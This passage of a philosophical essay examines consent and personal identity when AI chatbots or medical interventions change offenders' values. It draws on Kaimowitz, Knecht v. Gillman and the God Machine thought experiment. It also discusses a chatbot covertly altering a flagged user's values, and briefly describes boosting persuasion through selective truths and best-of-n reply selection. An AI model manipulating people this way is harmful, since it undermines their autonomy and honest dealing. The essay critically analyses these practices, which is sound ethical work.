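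Both safeguards protect people's values much less than their factual beliefs. A chatbot could strengthen the warehouse worker's wish for revenge by reminding him only of humiliations that really happened, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Selective truth worked even for conspiracy theories, as ordinary GPT-4o still raised belief in the theory it promoted by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. A correction also requires someone to tell the person what was done to him, which the provider in the flagged-user case has decided not to do.

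Controlling the largest companies would not be enough either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and selected the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Laws against manipulation may deter some operators, but a government could use the same method to try to make its critics ashamed of protesting, or an extremist group could use it to try to make recruits less squeamish about violence.

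## Whether consent is valid when freedom depends on it

Courts and philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether a prisoner's consent is valid when the board that wants it also decides when he goes home. The answer matters in the parole case because consent seems to be the natural safeguard against operators who would change people for their own ends. If the prisoner's consent to the programme is valid, it is hard to see how the parole board has wronged him.

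### What John Doe signed

The leading case is the Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973). In January 1955, Michigan committed an 18-year-old, whom the court called John Doe, to a state hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He was charged with murdering and raping a student nurse but never stood trial. In 1972, after he had spent more than 17 years there, two doctors at another state clinic proposed a study of "uncontrollable aggression". They planned to compare surgery on the amygdala, a part of the brain, with cyproterone acetate, a drug that reduces sex drive, in 24 patients committed on the same grounds as Doe. He was the only suitable candidate they found for the surgery.

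Doe signed a form agreeing that surgeons would place wires in his brain and destroy or remove any part they found abnormal. The form warned of infection, paralysis, difficulty in thinking and possible death, but not of dulled emotions, which the court later found such surgery causes. Doe also declared in the form that years of treatment had failed to control his "outbursts of rage". Yet according to Slovenko's *Psychosurgery*, he had shown no violent outbursts during his confinement, although he felt he had a problem with self-control.

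Slovenko, a law professor, served with a Catholic priest and an accountant on the committee that reviewed Doe's consent. Another committee reviewed the science, and both approved the plan. Shortly before the surgery, a lawyer named Gabe Kaimowitz heard about the plan, told a newspaper and sued, and the state dropped the study. The three judges still ruled on the general question, holding that people held against their will in Michigan's mental hospitals could not validly consent to experimental brain surgery.

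### Competence, knowledge and voluntariness

The judges held that valid consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary, and that all three were in doubt for a patient like Doe. They drew on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that an American tribunal set out when it tried Nazi doctors.

Competence means being able to understand the procedure and its risks rationally. The judges accepted that a detained patient might be intelligent enough for this. But staff had made nearly every decision for Doe since he was 18, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. The judges concluded that confinement had reduced his capacity to make such a major decision. This is their least convincing finding, because a man who is out of practice at making decisions may still be able to make one if he has time and an independent adviser.

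Informed consent requires knowledge, and nobody knew enough about the operation to inform a patient adequately. The witnesses agreed that scientists understood little about how this part of the brain affects behaviour, and there was evidence that the operation could increase rage as well as calm it. Requiring full knowledge would rule out the first trial of almost any treatment, but the judges allowed that people can consent to experiments whose risks are low. They called informed consent "a requirement of variable demands", meaning that consent must meet a higher standard when the procedure is more dangerous and harder to undo.

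Consent is voluntary when a person chooses without force, deceit or pressure. Doe's release might depend on his cooperation, and much smaller privileges did too. He testified that having a lamp in his room or permission to go on a picnic with his family mattered a great deal to him. He therefore had reason to agree with his doctors even if nobody threatened him.

The defendants replied that 13 other patients had written to say they did not want the surgery, which they took as evidence that patients could refuse. The judges answered that nobody had shown how these refusals came about, or that anyone had tried to get these men to agree. They added that the letters were irrelevant to whether a patient could give consent that the law did not allow. Slovenko explains that the men wrote to Kaimowitz after he had sued, and asked not to be invited to volunteer. It is easier to say no to a lawyer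 who is on your side than to a doctor who may influence your release, so the letters are weak evidence that patients were free from pressure. But they count against the finding on competence, because these men had also lived in the institution and had formed a clear preference.

### The freedom to generate ideas

The judges also gave a reason that would have applied even if Doe's consent had met all three conditions. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the expression of ideas. They reasoned that this protection would be meaningless if the state could damage a person's ability to have ideas, and that surgery which dulls emotion and memory can do so. Since the state had shown no compelling interest in operating, it could not accept a detained patient's consent. They made a similar argument about the privacy of the mind.

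*The Devil's Advocate*, a comment on the case in a psychiatric journal, objects that this reasoning could extend to medication, psychotherapy, schools and advertising, all of which intrude on people's thinking. It would plainly cover chatbots too. A second objection is that rights usually protect a person's choices. Legal commentators made this point against the Michigan judges, according to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), a report to the US government. If Doe was competent, his freedom of thought seems to include the freedom to decide what happens to his own mind.

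### What Doe said once he was free

While the case was under way, the court found Doe's detention unconstitutional. It ordered his release after a psychiatrist testified that he posed a minimal risk. In January 1973, while still in the clinic, Doe had told Slovenko that he would want the surgery even if he were not confined, as long as tests showed it would help. He denied that surgery was a way to get out, but called it "a step in obtaining my release".

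Doe later withdrew his consent, and the judges invited readers to compare this with his earlier answers. In Slovenko's account, Doe said that nobody had pressured him, but that he had agreed in order to look cooperative and improve his chances of release. He also said that he had since read articles and a book about psychosurgery and understood the risks better. His freedom and his knowledge had both changed, so we can't tell which mattered more. Either would be a reason to doubt the consent that both committees had accepted.

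The judges said that detained patients could consent to accepted brain operations, and might one day be able to consent to this one if it stopped being experimental. The decision therefore does not ban all treatment of people in custody.

### A vomiting drug in Iowa

*Knecht v. Gillman* (1973), decided by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, concerned a cruder method. Staff at a secure medical facility in Iowa injected inmates with apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, when they broke rules against things like swearing, lying or staying in bed, so that they would associate the behaviour with being sick. Other inmates could report a violation, and a nurse would then give the injection without a doctor's approval. The vomiting lasted between fifteen minutes and an hour. Staff had treated a few inmates without written consent, and those who did consent could not withdraw it.

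The judges held that calling this treatment did not exempt it from the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Without knowing consent, making someone vomit for a minor breach of the rules was cruel. But they did not ban the injections outright, and imposed three conditions instead:

- The inmate must sign a written consent that describes the treatment, its purpose, its risks and its effects, and tells him that he can end it at any time. A doctor must certify that he has read it, understands it and is competent to agree.
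- He can withdraw at any time. If he tells any member of staff that he wants to, they must give him a form to sign at once.
- A doctor must authorise each injection separately, relying on what a member of the professional staff has personally seen. Reports from other inmates are not enough.

The Iowa judges said almost nothing about the pressure that had worried the Michigan court. An inmate could sign the form to impress the staff and keep enduring the injections for the same reason. But because he has the right to withdraw, he can refuse any more after one injection, when he knows exactly what he agreed to. That gives him some protection that Doe would not have had, because Doe could not have withdrawn once the surgery was done.

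### The 1977 report on psychosurgery

The National Commission thought it unfair to exclude all prisoners from a treatment that might help them. It agreed with the Michigan court that institutions can weaken people's ability to choose freely, but rejected the idea that this was true of every inmate and that no evidence could show otherwise. It also had more encouraging evidence from two teams that had examined 61 adults who had undergone one of four kinds of psychosurgery. More than half had improved significantly, a few were worse, and the teams attributed no significant impairment to the surgery. But the four did not include the operation planned for Doe, and the commissioners did not think these pilot studies were enough to establish that any procedure was safe and effective.

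They therefore required other people's judgement in addition to the prisoner's consent. A national board would first have to find that the operation had a demonstrable benefit for the prisoner's disorder, preferably from results in patients who were not confined. A review board at a hospital separate from the prison would check his consent and the surgeon's competence. A court would then have to approve the operation, with a lawyer representing the prisoner. The review board and the court would also have to make sure that nobody had unduly influenced him with a promise of parole, a shorter sentence or release. The operation had to be intended to treat the prisoner's own disorder, so one meant mainly to protect other people would not qualify.

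One commissioner, the law professor Patricia King, dissented because the majority didn't require court approval for patients who had entered an institution voluntarily. She suggested that some of them might have "agreed" to enter in exchange for reduced criminal charges. Although she had no evidence that this happened, the majority also had none that voluntary patients were really freer.

European judges have been similarly suspicious of consent given in custody. *The various faces of vulnerability* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2023) describes *Juhnke v. Turkey*, in which a detained woman resisted a gynaecological examination until officials persuaded her to accept it. The European Court of Human Rights was not satisfied that her consent was free, partly because the authorities had complete control over her. Some legal scholars go further and would presume that prisoners can never voluntarily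 consent to medical procedures that the authorities initiate. That presumption seems too broad for the parole case, because the prisoner can say no once and keep his ordinary release date, whereas the woman could refuse only by continuing to resist the people who held her.

### Threats, offers and baselines

An offer is coercive when refusing it leaves a person in a bad position that the offerer controls. The parole board's proposal fits this definition, but whether such an offer makes consent invalid is a separate question.

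One argument is that prisoners have too little freedom to agree to anything voluntarily. Pugh and Douglas respond with the case of a dying patient who is offered a risky experimental operation. Her options are at least as bad as a prisoner's, yet most people think she can consent. Having only bad options therefore doesn't by itself invalidate consent.

Wertheimer and Miller (2014), in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers*, reject the idea of a coercive offer because they think only threats coerce. On the most influential account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than some baseline, and an offer if refusing it would not. A robber who demands your wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, since without him you would have kept both your wallet and your life.

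It is difficult to choose the baseline for judging whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs a task. The slave is clearly being coerced, even though the proposal looks like an offer because it improves on an ordinary morning. Alan Wertheimer handles such cases by comparing the proposal with the position the person ought to be in. The slave ought not to face beatings at all, so the proposal is a threat, and it coerces him if he has no reasonable choice but to comply.

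The two baselines can give opposite answers about the same programme. The table applies them to the parole case and two variations on it.

| Situation | Measured from what the prisoner would normally expect | Measured from what he is owed |
|---|---|---|
| His sentence is just, and he would otherwise stay until his ordinary release date | Offer | Offer |
| The board used to release men like him eighteen months early without any programme, though none had a right to it | Threat | Offer |
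| His sentence is eighteen months longer than he deserves | Offer | Threat |

The second row describes what could easily happen if a programme became popular. Boards might begin by rewarding prisoners who complete it and end up delaying release for everyone who doesn't. An approver should therefore check whether prisoners who refuse are being released later than they would have been before the programme began.

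Wertheimer's baseline also explains what was wrong in Doe's case. The state had no right to detain him, so if it hinted that surgery would help him get out, it was offering him freedom he was already entitled to in exchange for his consent.

Critics object that this approach neglects freedom. A guilty prisoner and an innocent one may face the same proposal and feel the same pressure, yet Wertheimer would say that only the innocent one is coerced. David Zimmerman thinks an offer can coerce if the person making it is keeping the recipient out of a feasible situation that the recipient would strongly prefer. The guilty prisoner would certainly prefer to be released without the programme, and the state is preventing that. Whether the offer coerces him then depends on whether releasing someone who may still be dangerous counts as feasible.

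Joel Feinberg also accepted that offers can be coercive, but thought that consent to some coercive offers is still valid. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving surgery only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg thought her consent could be valid because the millionaire, however badly he behaves, did not cause her predicament. The state did cause the prisoner's predicament by locking him up. Pugh and Douglas suggest that his consent might still be valid if the state violated no rights in doing so, which again depends on whether the sentence is just.

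I don't think the validity of consent should settle everything, because consent both makes it fair to treat someone in a certain way and is evidence of what they want.

 A just sentence may secure the fairness, but a man who wants to go home will say yes to many things he doesn't want.

### Offers a state should not make

Even valid consent may not be enough. Lene Bomann-Larsen argues that the person making an offer must also be in the right moral position to make it. A wife may tell her husband that she will stay if he gives up gambling, but it would be out of place for anyone else to make him that offer. Similarly, Bomann-Larsen thinks the state may offer an offender treatment only for the behaviour that led to his conviction, because that is what he must answer to the state for. Ryberg and Petersen (2011) set out and criticise her reasoning in *Neurotechnological Behavioural Treatment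 of Criminal Offenders*.

Ryberg and Petersen object that her standard, whether an offer respects the other person as a moral equal, is too vague to separate good offers from bad ones. They also ask why the state may try to prevent a repeat of one crime but not a different crime that it has strong reasons to expect. This is a good objection to her exact limit, but some limit still seems necessary. In the parole case, the programme deals with insults and the wish to be feared, which are closely connected to the stabbing. If the chatbot also tried to change the prisoner's religion or his opinion of the government, his signed consent would not make those beliefs a proper concern of the parole board.

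Germany and the Czech Republic have allowed sex offenders to choose surgical castration. The European anti-torture committee objected that consent is hardly free when the alternative may be indefinite confinement. *The kindest cut?* (McMillan 2014) disputes this objection, arguing, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge, that the men choose freely in order to repair their lives. But as Shaw (2014) explains, McMillan also thinks that officials use the prospect of indefinite detention to coerce a man if they intend it to be his reason for agreeing.

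Pugh and Douglas report Ryberg and Petersen's reply that a doctor may likewise expect fear of death to be a patient's reason for accepting a risky operation. The comparison is imperfect, because the doctor can't remove the danger, while the state could end the detention. Intentions are also hard to prove, but one practical test is whether the state would provide the treatment to a man whose release date it could not affect. The range of options matters too. According to BioEdge, the Czech government says that it can't afford the reversible drugs. If a state leaves out the milder treatment to save money, a man's choice of surgery over detention doesn't show that he would have chosen surgery over the drugs.

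### Whether consent should be required at all

In *Neurointerventions and Informed Consent*, Holmen (2021) questions whether the state needs an offender's consent at all. Holmen compares Helena, who refuses an injection that would prevent multiple sclerosis, with Andy, a repeat violent offender who refuses one that would reduce his aggression. Helena will suffer most of the harm from her refusal, whereas Andy's will mostly harm his future victims. Holmen argues that if the danger to them is great enough, it could outweigh Andy's refusal.

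A larger challenge to requiring consent is that states already imprison people without it. Prison takes away freedom of movement, damages relationships and can cause depression. Someone who accepts this has to explain why much milder interference with the body or brain always requires consent. Holmen's examples include adding omega-3 supplements to prisoners' food and passing a weak electric current through the scalp. People's ownership of their bodies doesn't explain the difference, since guards may carry a man to prison if he refuses to walk. Some participants in the discussions described in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* similarly asked why, if the law permits compulsory medication, it should treat brain stimulation with comparable effects differently.

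These arguments are strongest against the claim that consent is always necessary. They give less support to trying to change what someone values, because fish-oil capsules and prison walls are not designed to do that.

Holmen ends with a practical reason for keeping the consent requirement. Laws that impose anti-libidinal drugs often cover all serious sex offenders without requiring a full psychiatric assessment, so courts may order the drug for men whose motive was not sexual desire. Such a man may know that the drug won't help him, and asking for his consent gives him a chance to say so. But if taking the drug will get him home sooner, he may keep quiet about why he committed the crime.

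Other writers argue that denying prisoners the choice also wrongs them. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* defends a moral right to be offered such treatment. In *The Positive Dimension* (2025), Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen find support in European human rights law for a right to alter one's own mind without interference, including with drugs or brain technology. That right is easier to defend than a right to have the state provide the means, but the difference is small for a prisoner, who can get almost nothing unless the prison allows it.

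According to a 2023 article by the same three writers, mental disorders and brain injuries are common among prisoners, and a few months in prison may weaken self-control. These problems make prisoners' consent less reliable, but they also increase their need for treatment. A ban meant to protect prisoners from pressure to accept treatment could leave them with the problems that make them easy to pressure.

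### Applying the tests to the parole case

The prisoner in the parole case is in a much better position than Doe. A court convicted him, he knows when he will get out if he refuses, and the programme would not destroy part of his brain. Few prisoners would refuse eighteen months of freedom in exchange for about 78 hours of conversation, so his agreement is weak evidence that he wants to care less about being feared.

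He is probably competent, though someone should check for a brain injury or mental illness that affects his understanding. It is less certain that he knows enough. The psychologist tells him what the programme is for, but he should also hear that no trial has shown that such a programme makes prisoners less violent, and that staff and the board may read every word. Because the psychologist works for the prison, someone independent should explain these points and ask him to say in his own words what will happen if he refuses. *Exploring the Frontiers of Technology in Forensic Psychiatric Youth Care* notes that patients' beliefs about an offer can matter, as well as their formal freedom to decline it. A man who thinks that refusing will count against him later is under pressure even if he is mistaken.

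The National Commission's rule against using parole to influence a prisoner would probably rule out this offer. But the Commission wrote the rule for brain surgery, and if the requirements for valid consent vary with the intervention, a conversation in which he can argue back, and which he can leave, should not need the same protection. The rule would be more appropriate if the programme added a drug with lasting effects.

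The board could still reduce the pressure in two ways. The first is to bring his release forward by three months for each month he completes. Under the current offer, if he stops after four months, he loses the whole eighteen-month reduction, although he has done two thirds of the work. With monthly credit, he would keep twelve months and lose six, which would make it easier to leave if he disliked what was happening to him.

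The other change is to reward him for taking part, not for the opinions he expresses. The head of Michigan's mental health department testified that confined patients tend to tell their doctors what they think the doctors want to hear. If the board reads the transcripts, the prisoner has a strong reason to tell the chatbot that he no longer cares about being feared. The chatbot may then record a change that hasn't happened, and he can't use the conversations to find out whether he agrees with it. The board should see little beyond his attendance and any credible threats.

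With these changes, his consent could reasonably count as valid. Otherwise, he would have agreed to attend, but it would be doubtful whether he had freely agreed to change.

### Terms of service in the flagged-user case

The warehouse worker in the flagged-user case is not in custody, and the provider might argue that he consented when he accepted the safety clause in its terms of service.

We have no reason to think he is incompetent, but he lacks the knowledge that consent requires. Under the Nuremberg Code, a person must know the nature, duration, purpose and methods of an experiment. The clause covers none of these, and a reader would more naturally expect the company to block a message or call the police. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* adds that users don't really read such terms, though reading them wouldn't have helped him much.

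He also lacks the protections that the Iowa court required for a vomiting drug. Nobody has told him that he can withdraw consent. He could stop using the chatbot, but that is a different decision, and it may be hard for a man who talks to it most nights. *Two ethical concerns* warns that vulnerable people can come to depend on a persuasive technology and find it hard to stop.

Consent doesn't require knowing every detail, so a provider could seek it even if, as it may argue, telling the user everything would make the programme fail. The men in the sertraline trial knew they were in a trial, but not which tablets they were taking. A provider could similarly ask users in advance whether they would want the chatbot to try to talk them out of hurting someone if they ever seemed close to it. Those who said yes would know what might happen, though not when, and could change the setting later.

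Some people who know they have a bad temper might agree to let an AI system change it, much as a heroin user may choose an injection that blocks the drug's effects. Many of the users the provider worries about most would probably decline or ignore the question. The provider would then lack their consent, and a vague clause in the terms of service would not supply it.

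## Whether the changed person is the same person, and whose values count

Someone who agrees to have their values changed is deciding for a later self who may see things differently. If the prisoner in the parole case agrees to stop caring about being feared, the man who leaves prison will lack something that mattered to the man who agreed. One worry is that the programme would replace him with somebody else. Another is that he would survive but no longer be himself in the sense that matters to him and his family. People often confuse these two worries, but only the second is realistic.

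### Why the prisoner survives the programme

Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, separates numerical identity from narrative identity. Numerical identity is about whether a person today and a person in the past are the same person. Narrative identity is about who that person is, including what he believes, wants and values. If the programme left a numerically different person in the prisoner's place, it would in effect kill the prisoner. The board would be releasing a man who had never stabbed anyone, and the prisoner's daughter would have lost her father.

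The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person survives only if there is psychological continuity, which is built from direct connections between one time and another, such as remembering an event, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or desire. Connectedness is strong if at least half as many of these connections hold over a day as hold every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

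Suppose, for illustration, that nearly everyone keeps at least 10,000 connections from one day to the next. The prisoner would then need to keep 5,000 to meet the threshold. If a drug removed his wish to be feared overnight, along with a hundred related desires and plans, he would keep about 9,900. He would still speak the same language, remember the stabbing and love his daughter. A six-month programme would leave him even further above the threshold, because it changes him gradually and the chains of connections overlap.

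Other philosophers think a person is a human animal and survives as long as the animal lives. On their view, even severe Alzheimer's disease doesn't end a person's existence, though Pugh allows that it might on Parfit's view. On either view, almost no drug, stimulator or conversation that anyone could realistically use on an offender would threaten numerical identity.

### Which changes seem to make someone a different person

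Narrative identity is easier to disturb. Marya Schechtman, whose account Pugh describes, thinks that people's identities lie in the stories they tell to make sense of their lives. A story can include great changes, but the person must be able to explain those changes, and the story must broadly fit the facts. The prisoner could say that he used to need people to be afraid of him and that a programme helped him stop. The warehouse worker in the flagged-user case would probably say that he just got over it, and he would be wrong about an important part of his own life, even if his new wishes suited him.

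Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five experiments to find out which changes people think matter most. In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after an accident. Depending on the version, he is mentally unchanged afterwards or has lost one ability, such as his memory of his past or his moral conscience. Readers rated how strongly they agreed that he was "still Jim". In another, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one of 62 traits, and rated how much each would change a person.

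| What the person loses | Transplant: still Jim? (1 = completely agree, 7 = completely disagree) | Pill: how much the person changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | – |
| Perception | 2.7 | 38% |
| Memories | 3.7 | 39% |
| Desires and preferences | 3.7 | 40% |
| Personality traits, such as shyness | – | 52% |
| Moral traits | 4.8 | 61% |

The moral traits included vices. Removing criminality scored 65% and removing empathy 64%, so participants thought curing a criminal would change him about as much as removing someone's empathy would change them. The general finding seems solid, since *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records a successful replication in 2025. But even the Jim without a conscience scored only a little above 4, the neutral midpoint.

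The direction of the change also affects whether people see the changed person as the same person. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) had 140 people read about Gage, a railway worker who reportedly changed character after an iron bar went through his skull in 1848. Some read that a kind man became cruel, and others that a cruel man became kind. They rated him on a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person). Although the changes were equally large, the man who became kind averaged 2.61 and the man who became cruel 3.26.

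One explanation is that readers assumed the cruel man had lost control of himself. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, William Hirstein suggests that the real Gage may have seemed different because he had lost rational capacities. If so, the direction of change matters less than whether someone can still control their own behavior.

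Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that such experiments measure similarity rather than identity. People may say that Jim is "not the same person", as they might of a friend who has become bitter, without thinking that he is literally someone else. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this objection by asking about duties. They had 290 Americans imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved. When the patients were otherwise unchanged, 18% said that neither was their loved one, compared with 32% when both had lost their memories and 40% when both had lost their consciences. Participants were also more likely to say they would save neither patient when both had lost their consciences. This is some evidence against the objection, but people may also be less willing to save someone who no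 longer cares about them, regardless of whether they think that person is still their loved one.

### The good "true self"

A defender of the parole programme might use these findings to argue that becoming gentle would bring out the man the prisoner really is. Most people would probably find this argument natural. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman's *The True Self* reviews evidence that people believe everyone has a morally good "true self" deep inside. People, even misanthropes, tend to credit a man's true self if he becomes a loving father, but blame something more superficial if he becomes a neglectful one.

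What counts as good depends on who is judging. Liberals tend to attribute a man's homosexual desires to his true self, while conservatives don't. Lee and Feldman repeated two of the original experiments with 803 Americans and confirmed both results (*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, 2025). According to Chambers's summary (*Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, 2025), both liberals and conservatives saw more of the true self in changes that matched their own views. This effect of politics was much larger than in the original study.

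Judgements about a person's true self are therefore a weak reason to permit an intervention. Prison staff who value gentleness will see a man who has been made gentle as the real one, so they will think the change freed him. Officials who value obedience could say the same about making a critic obedient. Evidence does little to correct these judgements, because people believe in a good true self even when everything they know about someone suggests otherwise. Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one.

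When an offender hates his own outbursts, a much better reason for treating him is that he wants treatment. Calling the calmer man his true self does not strengthen that reason.

### Changes reported after deep brain stimulation

Patients who receive deep brain stimulation show how hard it can be to tell whether someone has changed at all. In interviews published in the early 2000s, some people with Parkinson's disease said they no longer recognised themselves or felt like themselves. Pugh also mentions patients who became hypersexual or apathetic. In an extreme case, a man bought several houses while his stimulator was on. By contrast, *Losing Meaning* describes patients who feel that stimulation has restored their former, more energetic selves.

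Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argue that the ethical debate has gone further than the evidence supports. The literature gives this claim some support. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 77 works, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and the like, ten were interview studies and only two reported quantitative data.

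Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found little evidence that lasting traits change after surgery. But most of the studies were too small to detect anything except large effects, and only one was a randomised trial. It is also hard to know what causes the changes that do occur. Parkinson's disease often causes depression and apathy, and the drugs for it can lead to gambling and hypersexuality. Patients who cut down on those drugs after successful surgery may become apathetic as a result. Marked changes may well be real but uncommon.

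Patients and their families don't always agree either. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 people with Parkinson's disease before and three months after surgery. Close relatives reported that the patients now thought less about consequences before acting, but the patients reported no such change.

An AI programme that relied on participants' own reports could miss changes like this one. Its evaluators should also ask people who knew the participants beforehand. But relatives have values too, and the true-self experiments suggest that if they welcome a change, they may think the person has changed very little.

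### What it proves if he is glad afterwards

Suppose the prisoner finishes the programme, loses his wish to be feared and says he is glad. The programme was meant to make him value gentleness, and a man who values gentleness will naturally approve of having become gentle, so the programme's designers can't simply count his approval in their favour.

His later approval may prove little. A gentle 19-year-old whom a gang trains to enjoy frightening people is also glad afterwards. If later approval were enough to justify changing someone, the gang would be justified too, and indoctrination would be easier to justify the more thorough it was.

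His gladness is still some evidence that the programme was good for him. Suppose 90% of participants would be glad if a programme had been good for them, and 80% would be glad even if it had been bad for them. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely should raise the chance that it was good from 50% to only about 53% if a participant is glad. If the participant regrets it, they should lower the chance from 50% to about 33%. Regret is stronger evidence because the programme tends to make participants glad whether or not it was good for them.

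His reasons matter as well. If he is glad because he sees his daughter every day, he is appealing to something he cared about before the programme. If he can say only that being gentle is better than being feared, his approval rests entirely on a value the programme produced.

Asking for approval beforehand avoids this circularity, because the programme hasn't yet changed the values the person uses to decide. If the prisoner refuses because he thinks being feared keeps him safe, this test rules out changing him, even if he might later have been grateful. But the gang's recruit may also have agreed beforehand, because he wanted to be hard. Prior agreement can show that a change wasn't imposed, but not that it was good.

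It is also unclear how long the earlier self's wishes should bind the later self. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can release him from it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later loses his ideals and asks her to. Tobia gave 140 people either this story or a reversed one, in which a young man who wants to keep the land later wants to give it away. When the man had become more generous, people agreed more strongly that he was the same person and could release his wife from her promise. Whether they thought the earlier self's wishes were still binding seems to have depended partly on whether they liked what the later self wanted.

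The prisoner shouldn't be able to commit himself in advance to finishing the programme. His agreement can allow the chatbot to start, but if he wants to stop after three months, it should stop, because it would be changing the mind of someone who no longer consents.

A third test is what he would approve if he knew all the relevant facts. He might learn that other men found his pride ridiculous, or how his sentence has affected his daughter. This test handles the two cases best, because the recruit might well refuse if he understood how the gang would harm him and his victims. But nobody can consult the fully informed prisoner, so an official has to imagine him, and may imagine someone who shares the official's values. Some men might also still prefer to be feared even if they knew every fact.

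### Choosing values one doesn't yet have

Some of the relevant facts may be impossible to learn in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. One example is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say they love it, but they are vampires now, and you can't know what it would be like for you. Paul suggests that in such cases people can choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

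The prisoner could choose the programme out of curiosity about who he would become. The board could not choose it for him on that basis, because its curiosity gives it no right to alter his mind. The change is also less mysterious to him than becoming a vampire would be. He can try a few sessions, talk to men who have finished, and remember times when an insult didn't bother him.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), is more optimistic that people can change their values rationally. An aspirant vaguely senses that something is worth valuing and works to understand its value better, as Ammann's Daniel did with jazz. If the prisoner already suspects that being feared isn't worth what he loses by it, a chatbot that argues with him could help him find out whether he is right. His later approval would then complete something he had begun. If he joined only to get out eighteen months early, he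 had no such aim at the start, though he might acquire it along the way. The warehouse worker had no chance to aspire in this way, because nobody told him there was anything to work towards.

A person's earlier values should therefore decide whether a change may begin, and his values during the process should decide whether it continues. Later approval can't make up for a lack of consent at either stage. These rules cover only what the person can authorise. The people he might hurt have interests that don't depend on his approval.

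### Punishing someone whose motives have changed

The prisoner is still the same man after his motives for offending have gone, so he is still responsible for the stabbing. Even so, it may seem pointless or even unfair to keep him in prison. The unfairness would be easy to explain if he were numerically a different person, since it is wrong to punish one man for another's crime.

Some philosophers think that a weaker connection to the past offender could still reduce the punishment someone deserves. Tobia, in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, mentions the suggestion that laws against prosecuting very old crimes rest partly on the idea that the person now shares less of the wrongdoer's identity. This is fairly plausible for a theft committed forty years ago, but much less so for a man who stabs someone on Monday and takes a pill on Tuesday that makes him gentle. His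 victim could reasonably complain if he were then treated as no longer deserving punishment.

Following intuitions about identity would also give strange results. In the same paper, Tobia asked people whether a man whose character had changed after brain surgery had the right to have research data about his earlier self destroyed. They were more willing to treat him as the same person, with the right to decide, if he had changed from cruel to kind (2.77 on the seven-point scale) than from kind to cruel (3.80). If courts followed such intuitions, an offender who became crueller in prison would have a better case for being let off than one who became kinder.

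Whether it still makes sense to punish the changed man depends on what the punishment is for. If the board establishes that he is no longer dangerous, there is no need to keep him locked up for other people's safety. But releasing him early might weaken the deterrent for others, and a change of motives doesn't alter how serious his crime was or how much he was to blame for it.

In 1991, an Idaho appeals court raised a similar concern that drugs that lower sexual drive might not make an offender suffer enough. Pugh and Douglas reply that this is at most an objection to using treatment instead of punishment, since a state can use both. They add that the concern troubles only those who think it wrong to punish people less than they deserve. Many people object only to punishing them more than they deserve.

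Holding someone responsible also involves more than punishing him. The prisoner can still apologise, pay compensation and answer his victim's questions. How well he can do this may depend on how he changed. A man who now understands why an insult didn't justify a stabbing can explain why it was wrong. If a drug has only quietened the prisoner's anger, he may be able to say only that he no longer feels it. Pugh and Douglas cite a related argument by Vincent, who thinks neurointerventions could make offenders less likely to commit crimes without making them more responsible agents.

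The parole board's decision depends largely on why the sentence is nine years. If the man deserves all nine for the stabbing, becoming gentle doesn't entitle him to leave early, though the board may still have reasons to show mercy. If the last eighteen months are only meant to protect the public, they serve no purpose once he is no longer dangerous, whether argument, medication or age changed him.

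## Whether preventing harm can justify change without consent

If changing a person always requires their consent, a dangerous man can keep his dispositions by refusing. The strangers he might stab haven't consented to the risk, and they have more to lose than he does. Anyone who wants to change him without his consent has to argue that the strangers' safety justifies it. Philosophers have tested this argument by imagining a computer that prevents murders and by comparing medical treatment with prison.

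### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions. It leaves people alone when they tell small lies or cheat on their partners. But when someone intends to commit murder and will inevitably do so, the computer alters the intention within nanoseconds. The would-be murderer believes he changed his own mind, out of revulsion at killing an innocent person. People know that the machine exists, but not how often it intervenes. It stops only acts that would have led to prison, so the prisons have closed.

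The argument for the machine is that nobody is free to murder now, since the law forbids and punishes it, so the machine only makes impossible what was already prohibited. It affects only people who decide to commit a serious crime. They lose some freedom, though a would-be murderer also avoids a life sentence. Savulescu and Persson think a world without victims is worth that loss, because freedom is only one value among several.

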